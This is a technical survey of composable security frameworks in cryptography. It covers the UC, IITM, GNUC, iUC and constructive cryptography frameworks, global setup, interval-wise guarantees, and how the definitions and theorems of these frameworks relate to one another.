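- γ may not start sessions of φ, either as its own subroutines or by sending an output to a machine that does not exist yet. Reference strings, clocks and ledgers satisfy this condition because they only answer requests. A global channel that delivers messages to any recipient the sender names would violate it.
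- Every protocol involved must give the adversary a list of its machines.
- The larger protocol ρ must respect the same limits on identities as the environments in the security proof, and must not run π and φ under the same session identifier.

Their example of a global clock shows why the limits on identities matter. The clock starts the next round of a session once every honest party registered for that session has reported that it has finished. If the environment could send a report in Alice's name, the clock would advance while Alice was still working, and a protocol that relied on synchronized rounds would fail. The security proof therefore excludes environments that impersonate existing parties, so the theorem covers only larger protocols that don't impersonate them either. Badertscher and colleagues use the clock to recover a 2017 argument that Bitcoin's underlying protocol can replace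 an ideal ledger inside a cryptocurrency. The original argument cited the GUC theorem, which does not treat identities in enough detail to support it.

### Are these theorems corollaries?

The designers of the IITM model hold that joint state and global setup need no special theorems, because both follow from ordinary composition. For joint state, the claim that one signing key with session identifiers realizes many independent signature functionalities is an ordinary realization claim, so the first IITM composition theorem lets a protocol designer replace those functionalities with the single-key protocol in any larger system. For global setup, the shared machine is part of the network, with tapes to both the protocol and the environment, so the argument for fixed networks applies directly.

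Badertscher and colleagues agree for a single session, and name IITM, iUC and reactive simulatability among the frameworks in which the result follows immediately. They object when there are many sessions whose participants and boundaries are determined only during a run, such as payment channels that all use one ledger. They argue that the IITM model can express these systems, but that all the sessions have to be analysed at once because the model only allows a system to be divided along its fixed tapes. Their own theorem derives the security of all the sessions from an analysis of one.

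Both claims can be right, because they concern different steps. Once someone has proved that a shared component behaves as it should, putting it into a larger system is ordinary composition, and UC has separate theorems for this step because of how it defines a protocol. Reducing many sessions that share state to one session takes a further argument. Canetti and Rabin's theorem relies on the identifier in each signature for this reduction, and the theorem on global subroutines relies on the conditions on γ and on identities. The IITM designers have reduction theorems for some protocols too, so the objection does not show that their model always requires a joint analysis. GNUC lies between the two approaches, with a separate theorem for joint state and an extension for certain shared functionalities.

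### Replacing the setup itself

In the theorem on global subroutines, the setup γ stays the same while π replaces φ. In practice, γ is also an idealization. A designer who has proved a payment protocol secure with an ideal ledger will want to run it with a real one.

Let γ′ be a protocol that realizes γ. Ordinary composition shows that π with γ′ is as secure as π with γ, because we can treat π as part of γ's environment. If π realizes φ in the presence of γ, then, by transitivity, π with γ′ is as secure as φ with γ. The designer might want the real setup on both sides, meaning that π realizes φ in the presence of γ′, but this does not follow because the simulator for π may have used a weakness of γ that γ′ lacks.

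For example, suppose γ gives every registered user the same random code x and also reveals x to the adversary. The real service γ′ keeps x secret from the adversary, and it realizes γ because a simulator can ignore x. In the protocol π, Alice fetches the code and sends it over an open network. The ideal protocol φ reveals to the adversary only that Alice has sent something.

In the presence of γ, π realizes φ because the simulator learns x from γ and can present it as Alice's message. In the presence of γ′, the simulator does not know x, but the environment can get x as an ordinary user of the service and compare it with the message, so it detects the difference. The more secure setup makes the security statement false because π leaks the code x, which is secret under γ′ but was not under γ.

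The replacement is safe if γ also realizes γ′, so that neither offers the adversary anything the other does not. It is also safe if the simulator for π only passes messages between the adversary and the setup, because the proof then works the same way with γ′ in place of γ. Otherwise, the designer has to keep the ideal setup in the final claim or prove the result again with the real one. The same limit applies in iUC, whose ordinary composition theorems justify replacing γ with γ′ in the real system but cannot establish the stronger conclusion when the simulator depends on what γ reveals.

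## Constructive cryptography: defining security without fixing a machine model

UC, GNUC, the IITM model and iUC all begin by defining a kind of machine, and they differ mostly in details of that machine, such as its address or its running time. Constructive cryptography instead begins with a few rules about how systems connect. Its composition theorem follows from these rules alone, so it holds for any kind of machine that satisfies them.

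### Axioms first, machines later

In *Abstract Cryptography*, Maurer and Renner (2011) follow the example of algebra, where a theorem proved from the group axioms holds for the integers under addition and for the points on an elliptic curve without a new proof for each. Cryptographers usually work in the opposite direction. They choose a model of computation, define algorithms in it, count steps, decide how many steps are efficient, and only then define security. Maurer and Renner accept that this order is sound in principle, but they object that many papers that follow it are less precise than this approach is meant to be, and that some get technical details wrong.

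Constructive cryptography divides its theory into levels of abstraction. At the level of abstract systems, a system is an object with interfaces, and the axioms describe the result of connecting two systems. The next level covers *discrete* systems, which exchange messages step by step. The level below that introduces efficiency, and lower levels can add a particular type of computer, timing, or physical effects such as side channels, where a device leaks secrets through, for example, its power consumption. A theorem about abstract systems holds at every lower level whose systems satisfy the axioms. A designer who proves security against unlimited computing power doesn't need to define efficiency.

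The approach also has a practical motive. Maurer points out that cryptographers have competing definitions of security for a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that Alice computes from a message and a secret key so that Bob can detect changes. The usual definition requires that an attacker cannot produce a valid tag for a new message. A stronger one requires that the attacker also cannot produce a second valid tag for an old message, and it is generally unclear who needs this. In constructive cryptography, a MAC is secure if it turns an insecure channel and a shared key into an authenticated channel, so the channel the designer needs determines the definition. Maurer, Rüedlinger and Tackmann (2012), in *Confidentiality and Integrity*, apply this test to encryption. They find some established definitions too weak and others stronger than necessary. The overly strong ones could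 lead designers to reject efficient schemes that would be good enough.

### Resources, converters and distance

A *resource* is a system with one interface for each party. The standard setting has three interfaces: A for Alice, B for Bob and E for Eve, the adversary. A shared key is a resource that outputs the same random string at A and B and nothing at E. Channels are also resources, and they differ in what they allow at E:

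| Channel | What Eve learns | What Eve can do |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | The messages | Delete, change or insert messages |
| Authenticated | The messages | Deliver or delete messages |
| Confidential | Only the lengths | Delete, change or insert messages |
| Secure | Only the lengths | Deliver or delete messages |

A *converter* is a system with an inside and an outside interface, such as Alice's encryption program. Its inside connects to one interface of a resource and its outside takes that interface's place, so the result is again a resource. Attaching the converter α to interface A of the resource R gives αᴬR. Two resources side by side, written R‖S, also count as one resource. According to the axioms, some neutral converter changes nothing, and the order of attachment at different interfaces makes no difference:

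> αᴬβᴮR = βᴮαᴬR

A *distinguisher* connects to all the interfaces of a resource and outputs a bit, so it plays the roles of both UC's environment and its dummy adversary. Its advantage is the difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 when connected to resource R and to resource S. The distance d(R, S) is the largest advantage of any distinguisher in a chosen class. A small distance means security against unlimited computing power if the class contains all distinguishers, and computational security if it contains only efficient ones.

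Distances satisfy the triangle inequality, d(R, T) ≤ d(R, S) + d(S, T). The composition proof needs one more property, namely that attaching the same converter to two resources cannot make them easier to tell apart:

> d(αᴬR, αᴬS) ≤ d(R, S)

To see why, suppose that D distinguishes αᴬR from αᴬS. A distinguisher that runs D and α internally then distinguishes R from S equally well. The inequality therefore holds whenever the chosen class contains this combined distinguisher. This closure condition is the only assumption about efficiency that the abstract theory requires.

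A protocol π is a pair of converters, one for Alice and one for Bob, and πR is the resource R with both attached. The protocol *constructs* S from R within ε if it meets two conditions:

> 1. d(π⊥ᴱR, ⊥ᴱS) ≤ ε
> 2. For some converter σ, d(πR, σᴱS) ≤ ε

In the first condition, the converter ⊥ blocks Eve's interface and puts the resource into the mode where nobody attacks, so the protocol must work when there is no adversary. In the second, σ is a simulator attached to Eve's interface of the ideal resource.

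The second condition alone would accept a protocol in which Alice's and Bob's programs never deliver a message. The secure channel in the table lets Eve delete messages, so a simulator could imitate these programs well enough by deleting every message. The first condition rejects the protocol, because the ideal channel delivers every message once ⊥ blocks Eve's interface.

### The one-time pad as an equation

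The one-time pad constructs a secure channel SEC from a key KEY and an authenticated channel AUT. Alice's encryption program is the converter otp-enc, and Bob's decryption program is the converter otp-dec. The claim that the pad is secure becomes an equation between two resources:

> otp-decᴮ otp-encᴬ (KEY ‖ AUT) ≡ simᴱ SEC

The simulator sim is a converter that turns a length into a random string of that length, and ≡ means that the two resources behave identically. The error ε is therefore 0, even if the class contains all distinguishers. The first condition also holds, because Bob receives Alice's message in both systems when nobody interferes.

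The same notation describes what the pad achieves over an insecure channel. If Eve replaces the ciphertext c with another string c′ of the same length, Bob computes c′ ⊕ k, which equals m ⊕ (c ⊕ c′). Eve can therefore add an offset of her choice to the message, but she cannot read it. Maurer calls the resulting resource an XOR-malleable channel. It gives Eve the message's length and accepts an offset from her. The simulator shows her a random c and, when she sends c′, passes c ⊕ c′ to the ideal channel.

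Eve cannot change the message in any other way. If she swaps the two halves of the ciphertext, c₁ and c₂, Bob receives the halves of the message in their original order, each XORed with c₁ ⊕ c₂.

### Composition from three rules

Suppose that π constructs S from R within ε, with simulator σ, and that π′ constructs T from S within ε′, with simulator σ′. Running π′ on top of π then constructs T from R within ε + ε′. Maurer's proof of the second condition takes four steps. Protocols attach at A and B and simulators at E, so the superscripts can be left out:

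1. By assumption, d(πR, σS) ≤ ε. Attaching π′ to both resources cannot increase the distance, so d(π′πR, π′σS) ≤ ε.
2. Since π′ and σ attach at different interfaces, π′σS = σπ′S.
3. By assumption, d(π′S, σ′T) ≤ ε′. Attaching σ to both resources gives d(σπ′S, σσ′T) ≤ ε′.
4. By the triangle inequality, d(π′πR, σσ′T) ≤ ε + ε′.

The simulator for the combined protocol is σσ′. The first condition follows in the same way, with ⊥ in place of the simulators.

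A MAC constructs an authenticated channel from an insecure channel and a key. Encryption then constructs a secure channel from the authenticated one and a second key. If each step has an error of 2⁻⁶⁰, the two steps together have an error of at most 2⁻⁵⁹.

The theorem also holds when other resources run in parallel, provided that the distinguishers in the class can simulate them. Encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring is not secure alongside a machine that factors large numbers, but the theorem does not cover such a machine because it is not an efficient resource.

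The proof involves no messages, addresses or steps, and Maurer notes that it would hold even for systems with analog connections. The flipper counterexample to UC05 has no direct counterpart, because the interfaces exist before the run starts, as in a fixed network.

### Explicit errors and sets of resources

A typical UC theorem states that some probability is negligible, so it gives no concrete bound for a 128-bit key. UC05 did let designers state such bounds, but constructive cryptography includes the bound ε in its basic definition.

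The closure condition complicates this for computational security. A distinguisher that runs a converter internally becomes slower, and after absorbing enough converters it may no longer count as efficient. Maurer concedes that a class of efficient distinguishers that is closed under this operation has to be asymptotic, like polynomial time. Jost and Maurer's *Overcoming Impossibility Results in Composable Security using Interval-Wise Guarantees* (2020) presents a later form of the theory that avoids the problem. Its error ε is a function that assigns a bound to each distinguisher D, typically the probability that a modified version of D solves some hard problem. When a designer attaches π′, the bound for D changes from ε(D) to ε(Dπ′), where Dπ′ is the distinguisher that runs π′ internally. The new bound accounts for the extra work without a prior definition of which distinguishers are efficient.

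The later form also treats every specification as a set of resources. An authenticated channel, for instance, can be the set of all channels that guarantee who sent a message, whether or not they hide its contents. If R and S now stand for such sets, π constructs S from R when

> πR ⊆ S

The condition πR ⊆ S means that applying π to any resource in R gives a resource in S. Constructions compose sequentially because if πR ⊆ S and π′S ⊆ T, then π′πR ⊆ π′S ⊆ T. A simulator is one way to describe a useful set S. Another is an error bound, which enlarges a set by adding every resource close enough to one of its members.

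Maurer and Renner introduced sets of resources in 2011 because a single ideal functionality must either give a party an ability or withhold it. In a typical Diffie-Hellman key agreement, one party can influence the key, but the protocol does not guarantee her this influence. Maurer and Renner model this as a resource with a button for setting the key and a *filter* that covers the button. Every party has at least the filtered access and at most the unfiltered access.

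UC functionalities can achieve much of this by behaving differently once a party is corrupted. The sets are more useful for coercion, which concerns what a party could do under pressure. Alice may be able to use her ciphertext to convince Eve of what she sent, so the secure channel that encryption constructs needs a button that lets Alice leak her message.

The distinction between resources and converters also changes how the theory treats signatures. Canetti describes a signature scheme by an ideal functionality. This functionality sends requests to the adversary, which caused problems with interruptions and running time. Maurer finds such a functionality surprising, because parties sign and verify locally, which makes a signature scheme a pair of converters. The ideal resource is then an authenticated channel, and its definition doesn't need to specify what a signature looks like.

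### No central adversary

The setting with Alice, Bob and Eve has a single adversary, but the general theory has no built-in adversary. Any party may be dishonest, and each dishonest party gets a separate simulator at its own interface. In UC, one adversary controls all corrupted parties, so one simulator can pass information between them.

Suppose two dishonest bidders in an auction have no other way to communicate, but the auction protocol lets them hide signals to each other in its messages. A joint simulator can reproduce the signals because it has access to both interfaces. Separate simulators can do so only if the ideal auction provides a link between the bidders. Without that link, the protocol does not meet the definition that requires separate simulators, as it should not if the auction is supposed to prevent collusion.

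For two parties, the definition consists of four equations, one for each combination of honest and dishonest parties. Maurer (2012), in the slides *Abstract Cryptography and secure MPC*, uses three of them for a short proof that commitment is impossible without a setup. Alice's systems stand on the left and Bob's on the right. The only real resource is a channel, which disappears from the notation because it simply connects the two sides:

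1. If both parties are honest, π₁π₂ ≈ S.
2. If only Alice is honest, π₁ ≈ Sσ₂.
3. If only Bob is honest, π₂ ≈ σ₁S.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives S ≈ Sσ₂σ₁S. An ideal commitment would therefore have to look like two ideal commitments in a row with some converter between them. This is impossible because the converter must commit to a bit in the second commitment as soon as Alice commits in the first, or Bob will not learn that she has committed. The converter has no information about Alice's bit at that point, so if she chose it at random, Bob later sees the wrong bit at least half the time.

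The argument also bounds the error. If each ≈ allows an error of ε, then S and Sσ₂σ₁S are at most 3ε apart by the triangle inequality. But a distinguisher that chooses Alice's bit at random can tell them apart with an advantage of at least 1/2, so every commitment protocol that uses only a channel has an error of at least 1/6.

### Can the theory do without machines?

One objection is that a theorem about abstract systems is of little use until someone describes actual systems that satisfy the axioms. In 2011, Maurer and Renner formalized only the abstract level and left the lower levels to future papers, along with a detailed comparison with earlier frameworks.

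The difficulties with running time return at those lower levels. The axioms require that attaching a converter to a resource always gives another resource. The returner and the echo are each efficient, but their combination never stops. If resources are defined as efficient systems, this pair violates the axiom, so a concrete version of the theory needs a rule that excludes one of them.

Maurer's theory of *random systems* makes this concrete for discrete systems. A random system gives the probability of each possible output, conditional on all earlier inputs and outputs and the latest input. Two programs with the same probabilities are the same system, so proofs don't depend on how the programs are written. Maurer and colleagues use random systems to model channels, keys and encryption. When two systems connect, a message passes back and forth until one produces an output at an external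 interface.

Jost and Maurer's version also prevents endless loops. A resource answers each query at the interface where it arrived, so a channel cannot push a message to Bob, and he has to ask whether one has arrived. A converter may make only a bounded number of queries before it answers its own user, a rule that the returner violates.

Using random systems largely resolves the objection for security against unlimited computing power. For computational security, Maurer and colleagues only remark that efficiency can be defined in ways that are preserved under composition, such as by polynomial bounds on running time. Explicit reductions make the choice of definition less important, but someone still has to judge whether the modified distinguisher is fast enough for the hardness assumption to apply. The abstract axioms also allow quantum systems, and Portmann and Renner's analysis of quantum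 key distribution applies the theory to resources that exchange quantum states.

*Constructive Cryptography in HOL* (Lochbihler and Sefidgar, 2018) formalizes the framework in Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. It extends CryptHOL, a library for game-based proofs, with an abstract model of random systems and with rules for composing them and proving them equal. *Formalizing Constructive Cryptography using CryptHOL* (Lochbihler, Sefidgar and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier efforts to formalize frameworks such as UC had limited success. Its case study constructs a secure channel from a key, a random function and an insecure channel.

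This is good evidence that the definitions are precise enough for formal proof. But the case study is simple and concerns information-theoretic security, so it does not test how well the theory handles efficiency. Lochbihler and Sefidgar call their work a first step towards a full compositional framework.

### The simulator commitment problem

If the encryption key is short, an adversary who corrupts Alice after seeing a ciphertext can detect the simulator, because probably no key decrypts the simulator's random ciphertext to the real message. Cryptographers call this the *simulator commitment problem*, because the simulator is committed to its outputs before it has the information needed to produce them correctly. Similar problems arise with password-based security and identity-based encryption, where a person's name serves as her public key.

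Jost and Maurer find drawbacks in the existing solutions. *Non-committing encryption* lets the simulator find a suitable key afterwards, but without interaction or an idealized hash function, the key has to grow with the amount of traffic. Some researchers give the simulator more computing power than the environment, which does not help when no suitable key exists. Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk put a security game inside the ideal functionality, so later proofs that use the functionality need a reduction to that game. Conditional reactive simulatability excludes the sequences of events that cause the problem, but this also excludes some possible attacks.

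### A separate simulator for each interval

Jost and Maurer stop requiring one simulation to be consistent throughout the run. In their main example, Alice encrypts each message and adds a MAC to the ciphertext. The two keys are independent, and the environment can make either one leak at any time. A designer would expect these guarantees:

- Until either key leaks, Eve learns only the lengths of the messages and cannot insert her own.
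- If only the encryption key has leaked, Eve can read messages but still cannot insert any.
- After the MAC key has leaked, Bob still receives the right messages if nobody interferes.

One ideal channel can describe all of this. It reveals messages to Eve once either key has leaked, and it accepts messages from her once the MAC key has leaked. It reveals messages even if only the MAC key has leaked, because ordinary encryption may not protect them from an attacker who can send Bob altered ciphertexts.

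The MAC itself causes no difficulty. The ideal authenticated channel shows the simulator everything Alice sends, so it can choose a MAC key, compute genuine tags and reveal that key if it leaks. The encryption step runs into the simulator commitment problem, because the simulator at first knows only lengths. Jost and Maurer therefore replace the single statement about encryption with three:

| Interval | Error | What a simulator can do |
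|---|---|---|
| From the start until either key leaks | Depends on the security of the encryption scheme | Encrypt meaningless messages of the right length |
| After the encryption key leaks | 0 | Encrypt the real messages under a key that it chose |
| After the MAC key leaks | 0 | Encrypt the real messages under a key that it chose |

The second simulator's output does not have to be consistent with the first one's ciphertexts, so it is enough for the scheme to have standard security against chosen-plaintext attacks, in which the attacker sees encryptions of messages she chose.

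To define an interval, Jost and Maurer modify both systems to refuse all queries before it begins and halt when it ends. The modified systems must then behave identically, up to the permitted error. Allowing for the interval and the error in a different order can change the result, so the definition combines them in a fixed way.

The new statements have their own composition theorem. If a second protocol uses the channel and has its own intervals, each pair of intervals, one from each protocol, gives an interval for the combined protocol that begins when both have begun and ends when either ends. The errors add, after the usual adjustment of the distinguishers. A designer can analyse the second protocol with the one ideal channel, without repeating the case distinction about leaked keys. Two protocols with three intervals each can produce nine statements, although some of the combined intervals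 may be empty.

### Commitments without a setup, and weaker guarantees

Interval-wise guarantees also allow a composable definition of commitments without a setup. The impossibility proof relies on π₁ ≈ Sσ₂ holding for the whole run, but Jost and Maurer require it only until Alice opens the commitment. For a dishonest Alice, they use a different ideal resource, which accepts any string c and computes the committed value f(c) itself. The definition allows f to be inefficient, as it must be if the commitment hides its contents. The string must determine the value uniquely, so the definition covers only perfectly binding schemes. A variant of ElGamal encryption satisfies it under the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption.

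Jost and Maurer then apply the definition to a coin toss that Manuel Blum designed for two people on the telephone. It works like Canetti and Rabin's coin toss for deriving reference strings, except that Alice and Bob each contribute a single random bit, and Alice commits to hers first. The composed protocol guarantees an unbiased result, which is enough for a lottery. However, when the commitment opens, a party might learn something that distinguishes the result from a truly random bit, so the coins cannot replace a common reference string. Alice can also refuse to open her commitment after seeing the result, but she can do that with a UC commitment too.

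In 2015, Hofheinz, Christian Matt and Maurer concluded that the standard game-based security definition for identity-based encryption was too weak for composable security. Jost and Maurer attribute that result to the requirement of a single simulator, and they give an interval-wise specification that corresponds exactly to the standard definition.

Under the new statements, a ciphertext may still be usable as evidence. Suppose Eve taps the line and gives Carol a ciphertext before Alice publishes the message and the key. Carol can later check that the key decrypts the ciphertext to the message, which convinces her that Eve was listening. A protocol that has to prevent this needs a simulator that still works after the publication, and therefore needs non-committing encryption.

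The guarantees that start at a later event are also narrow. The modified systems refuse all earlier queries, so a statement that starts when the encryption key leaks covers only runs in which nobody used the channel before the leak. None of the three statements covers a message that Alice sends before the leak and Bob receives after it. Jost and Maurer call this part of their definition "rather simple (and restricted)" and describe the general problem as delicate.

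A third weakness is that the security bound gets worse as the number of cases grows. Each statement covers a case fixed in advance, but the environment can choose during the run which key leaks. If each of n cases fails with probability at most ε, the probability that any of them fails may be as high as nε. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 corrupted parties out of 100, so nε exceeds 1 even when ε is 2⁻⁸⁰, and the bound is useless. Jost and Maurer know of very few applications where the adversary's freedom to choose during the run seems to make a meaningful difference, but they leave open when their weaker statements are enough in practice.

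## How far results carry over, and why several frameworks remain in use

Jost and Maurer explicitly change what a security proof guarantees. The other frameworks seem to share one definition, in which a simulator must make the ideal system look like the real one. But they differ in how much the simulator may depend on the adversary and the environment, and a protocol can be secure under one rule and insecure under another. The known examples are artificial, so designers of ordinary protocols can usually ignore them, but anyone who proves a theorem in one framework and cites it in another cannot.

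### Which machine comes first

*On the Relationships Between Notions of Simulation-Based Security* (Datta, Küsters and colleagues, 2005) states the competing definitions in a single notation. Let P be the real protocol, F the ideal functionality, A the adversary, S the simulator and E the environment. The sign ‖ joins machines running together, and ≈ means E cannot tell the systems on either side of it apart.

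| Definition | Order of choice | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Strong simulatability | There is an S such that, for every E | E‖P ≈ E‖S‖F |
| Strong black-box | There is an S such that, for every A and every E | E‖A‖P ≈ E‖A‖S‖F |
| Weak black-box | For every A there is an S such that, for every E | E‖A‖P ≈ E‖A‖S‖F |
| Universal | For every A there is an S such that, for every E | E‖A‖P ≈ E‖S‖F |
| Standard | For every A and every E there is an S | E‖A‖P ≈ E‖S‖F |

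Under strong simulatability, the environment attacks the protocol directly. In the two black-box definitions, the simulator sits between F and an unchanged adversary, and in the last two definitions it replaces the adversary. The definitions generally become easier to satisfy further down the table, because a simulator chosen later can depend on more of the other machines. UC uses the universal definition, the IITM model mainly uses strong simulatability, and reactive simulatability uses the standard definition by default.

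In *Comparing Two Notions of Simulatability* (2005), Hofheinz and Unruh showed that the standard and universal definitions of simulatability differ. In their example, the ideal machine takes one string each from the environment and the adversary and announces who sent the longer one, with ties going to the adversary. The real machine also takes two strings but always announces the adversary. The environment can therefore recognise the ideal system only by sending a longer string than the simulator does. Under the standard definition, the simulator may depend on the environment, so it can send a string longer than any that this environment is likely to produce. Under the universal definition, the environment is chosen after the simulator, so it can be one that sends a longer string.

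The contest requires an ideal machine that accepts strings of any length, which a framework with a fixed time limit for each machine would not allow. For such frameworks, Hofheinz and Unruh replaced length with computing power, measured by time-lock puzzles. Their candidate puzzle is to compute 2 to the power 2ᵗ modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. The obvious method is to start with 2 and square t times in a row, but anyone who knows the primes can first reduce the exponent and finish quickly. The ideal machine can therefore use the primes to check answers it could not have found without them. It sends each side a puzzle of random difficulty and reveals that it is the ideal machine only if the environment solves its puzzle and the other side does not. This version assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

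If the two systems must behave identically, the order makes no difference. To prove this, Hofheinz and Unruh use an environment that draws all its messages at random, so that every finite sequence of messages has some chance of occurring. A simulator that matches the real system exactly for this environment must match it after every possible sequence, so it works for every other environment too. This applies to the one-time pad, for example. The argument fails once the definition allows a small error, because the random environment imitates any particular attack so rarely that even a large error in that attack adds almost nothing to the total error.

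Hofheinz and Unruh call their separating example artificial and leave open whether a more "cryptographic" one exists. Even so, they did not know how to prove a composition theorem for polynomially many concurrent protocols under the standard definition, because in every such proof they knew, the environment is chosen after the simulator.

The gap closes if the environment's running time may grow with the length of its external input. Datta and colleagues outline the argument, which they credit to Canetti. A universal environment can read the description of any other environment from its input and run it, so a simulator chosen for the universal environment works for all the others. Hofheinz and Unruh had heard of Canetti's result and saw no contradiction, because the input is chosen after the simulator and in effect sets the environment's time limit.

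All the usual definitions coincide in the IITM model, partly because it gives its environments this kind of input and partly because of how it limits adversaries. An adversary and the protocol together must meet the running-time condition the model sets for protocols, and a dummy adversary always does.

### When a message leads nowhere

Datta and colleagues found two less visible features of a framework that also affect its definition of security. One is the choice of the *master process*, the machine that becomes active when no other machine has a message to handle. In UC, the master process is the environment. In Pfitzmann and Waidner's original asynchronous model, it was the adversary or the simulator, and a later version also allowed the environment.

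Suppose the real protocol receives a bit from the environment and passes it to the adversary. The ideal functionality does the same if the bit is 1, but drops it if it is 0. If the simulator is the master process, it becomes active when the functionality drops the bit and can act as if a 0 had arrived. If the environment is the master process, it regains control and the simulator never runs, so the simulator cannot report anything. Datta and colleagues use this example to show that universal simulatability in the original asynchronous model was strictly weaker than Canetti's notion. They recommend that the environment always be the master process.

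The other feature is whether a machine that only forwards messages can be inserted undetected. Universal simulatability allows a different simulator for each adversary, whereas strong simulatability requires a single simulator, fixed in advance, that works for all of them. The natural candidate for that single simulator is the one for an adversary that forwards everything. But if every machine has a fixed time limit, the environment can send more useless messages than the forwarder can carry, and can detect it when messages stop arriving. Datta and colleagues prove that, when the environment is the master process, universal simulatability implies strong simulatability exactly when an undetectable forwarder exists for every protocol under consideration.

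No such forwarder exists in general in Canetti's 2001 model or in reactive simulatability, with its message buffers. This contradicts a 2004 claim by Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner that universal and black-box simulatability were equivalent in their framework. It also means Canetti's composition theorem does not automatically preserve black-box security, so a designer who proves every component secure in the black-box sense may get only universal security for the whole system.

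Datta and colleagues obtained these results in a process calculus, a formal language for describing machines that exchange messages. Its machines can reject messages without using up any of their running time. This means a suitable forwarder exists for a class of "standard protocols" that includes those commonly studied, and for these protocols the universal and strong definitions agree. The forwarder needs information about which messages the protocol will accept, so the result does not cover every protocol.

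### Translating UC into the IITM model

Even if two frameworks agree on the order of choice, a theorem from one does not automatically carry over to the other, because it is about machines that the other does not define. *Embedding the UC Model into the IITM Model* (2022) gives a translation for complete protocols. To their knowledge, Rausch, Küsters and Chevalier were the first to relate two complete frameworks. Earlier work had compared single aspects, such as running time, or several definitions within one model.

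They list fourteen differences between the two models, seven of which concern how messages find their recipients. The translation turns every program in a UC protocol into an IITM machine with unlimited copies, and reproduces the rest of UC with additional machines and message headers:

| Feature of UC | How the translation reproduces it |
|---|---|
| A sender names the recipient's program, PID and SID | Tapes connect every pair of programs, and each copy accepts only messages with its own PID and SID |
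| The recipient learns who sent a message | Every machine attaches its true identity to what it sends |
| A sender can describe the recipient by a condition | A helper machine lists all machines in the session and finds the oldest match |
| The adversary cannot create protocol machines | A copy that the adversary creates does nothing until the environment or another protocol machine contacts it |
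| The environment may only use certain identities | A filter in front of the protocol drops inputs under other identities |
| The adversary gets at least as much import as the protocol | The simulator asks the helper machine for the protocol's import and adds what it lacks |
| A machine can start a program written during the run | A universal machine runs whatever program its label contains |

The last row is there for completeness, since Rausch and colleagues find that virtually all published UC protocols fix their programs in advance.

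The translation also had to change how import is encoded. Import in UC is a binary number, so a message of about k bits could carry an import of 2ᵏ. This is harmless in UC because the environment starts with a limited amount of import and cannot create more. IITM environments have no such limit, so the translation encodes import as a string of ones. An environment that can write only polynomially many symbols can then send only a polynomial amount of import.

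The main theorem is that if a protocol π realizes a protocol φ in UC, then the translation of π realizes the translation of φ in the IITM model. The main difficulty in the proof is that a UC simulator would stop too early, because a UC adversary stops when its import runs out, whereas the IITM dummy adversary forwards messages for as long as the environment sends them. The proof puts the simulator inside a wrapper that supplies extra import whenever the protocol receives import or a long message arrives. The total import stays polynomial because it depends only on the security parameter and on what an efficient environment has sent. This gives a simulator for one session, and the IITM model's composition theorem extends the result to any number of sessions.

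Results from the UC composition theorem also carry over. Rausch and colleagues also derive them directly from the IITM theorem by moving all sessions of the subroutine into a separate group of machines, which the designer can then replace as a unit. The same technique allows a new kind of replacement. If each session of an ideal signature functionality represents one key, a designer can, under certain conditions, use one signature scheme for some keys and another for the rest.

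A translated protocol can work with any other IITM protocol. For example, a designer could take a functionality and its realization from the UC literature and call them from a protocol that reuses keys across sessions and has only local SIDs, a combination that UC alone did not support.

### Errors that the translation brought to light

The work on the translation exposed further errors in UC, in the version that the *Journal of the ACM* published in 2020. One concerns the limits Canetti introduced in 2018 on which identities the environment may use. UC allowed such a limit to depend on the state of the whole system. For example, a limit might permit an identity only if a machine with that identity exists. A larger protocol satisfies this limit because its machines exist when they call the subroutine. In the composition proof, however, the environment runs those machines internally, so they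 no longer exist as separate machines. The environment therefore breaks the limit, and the proof fails. Rausch and colleagues construct a counterexample to the composition theorem. Their repair makes the limit depend only on the messages between the caller and the session it calls, which stay the same when the caller moves into the environment.

They also found that an adversary could reveal its own program to the protocol's machines, which also breaks the theorem. Earlier versions had prevented this, and they consider the change an oversight. A third problem is that the theorem needs additional assumptions when the larger protocol addresses messages by a condition instead of a full identity. They propose a repair for each error and expect all the repairs to be compatible with published protocols. They knew of no published proof that the repair to the identity limits would exclude. Strictly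 speaking, the results that carry over are therefore those of a slightly corrected UC.

### Why the translation does not work in reverse

For simulators that obey UC's rule on running time, realization in the IITM model implies realization in UC. Translating a protocol from UC to the IITM model therefore preserves insecurity as well as security. If simulators need not obey the running-time rule, the implication fails, assuming time-lock puzzles exist.

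The counterexample resembles the one by Hofheinz and Unruh. The environment chooses a difficulty and tries to solve a puzzle of that difficulty. The real protocol then always outputs "real". If the environment has succeeded, the ideal protocol gives the simulator an equally hard puzzle and outputs "ideal" if the simulator fails. In the IITM model, the simulator's running time may depend on the environment, so it can solve any puzzle that the environment can. In UC, the simulator's running time is limited by the import it receives from the environment. An environment can provide the minimum import, choose a puzzle slightly too hard for the simulator, and still solve it because its own running time is bounded by a larger polynomial.

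Rausch and colleagues argue that UC is too strict about which simulators it allows. An ideal protocol may also be used as a subroutine, where environments with any polynomial running time can interact with it through the dummy adversary. It has to be secure against them anyway, so a simulator with similar power does not weaken the guarantee. Their argument is convincing because the IITM composition theorem holds for this larger class of simulators. However, it does not help a designer who wants to cite the result in UC, which still does not allow the simulator.

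There are three other obstacles:

- Some IITM protocols do not meet UC's running-time rule, including practical protocols that have to deal with malformed network messages.
- UC requires an interface through which the adversary can test whether a machine with a given identity belongs to a session. If a party contacts a particular subroutine only when a secret bit is 1, this test reveals the bit. An IITM protocol can keep the existence of its subroutines secret.
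- UC's composition theorem requires sessions that do not interact, so it does not fit IITM protocols whose sessions share state. Putting all their sessions into one UC session would again make the result hard to use in ordinary UC protocols.

One could therefore translate at most a restricted class of IITM protocols into UC, and Rausch and colleagues leave this to future work. Their theorem also does not cover GNUC or constructive cryptography.

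### Simplified frameworks

Two frameworks are easier to relate when one is a deliberate restriction of the other. Canetti wants UC to handle practically any cryptographic task. Signatures, for example, involve only local computation, and the number a party will produce is not fixed in advance. Most protocols for secure function evaluation do not need this generality, since they have a known set of parties and a known number of interactions.

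Canetti, Cohen and Lindell (2014) designed SUC for these tasks in *A Simpler Variant of Universally Composable Security for Standard Multiparty Computation*. They explain that UC's generality may deter cryptographers who are used to analysing protocols in isolation and feel overwhelmed by the differences. They relate SUC to the full UC framework rather than offering it as a replacement, so a designer can write a proof under SUC's simpler rules and then use the protocol in a larger UC system. Camenisch and colleagues showed that SUC is also a special case of iUC, which gives SUC protocols a second route into a more general framework.

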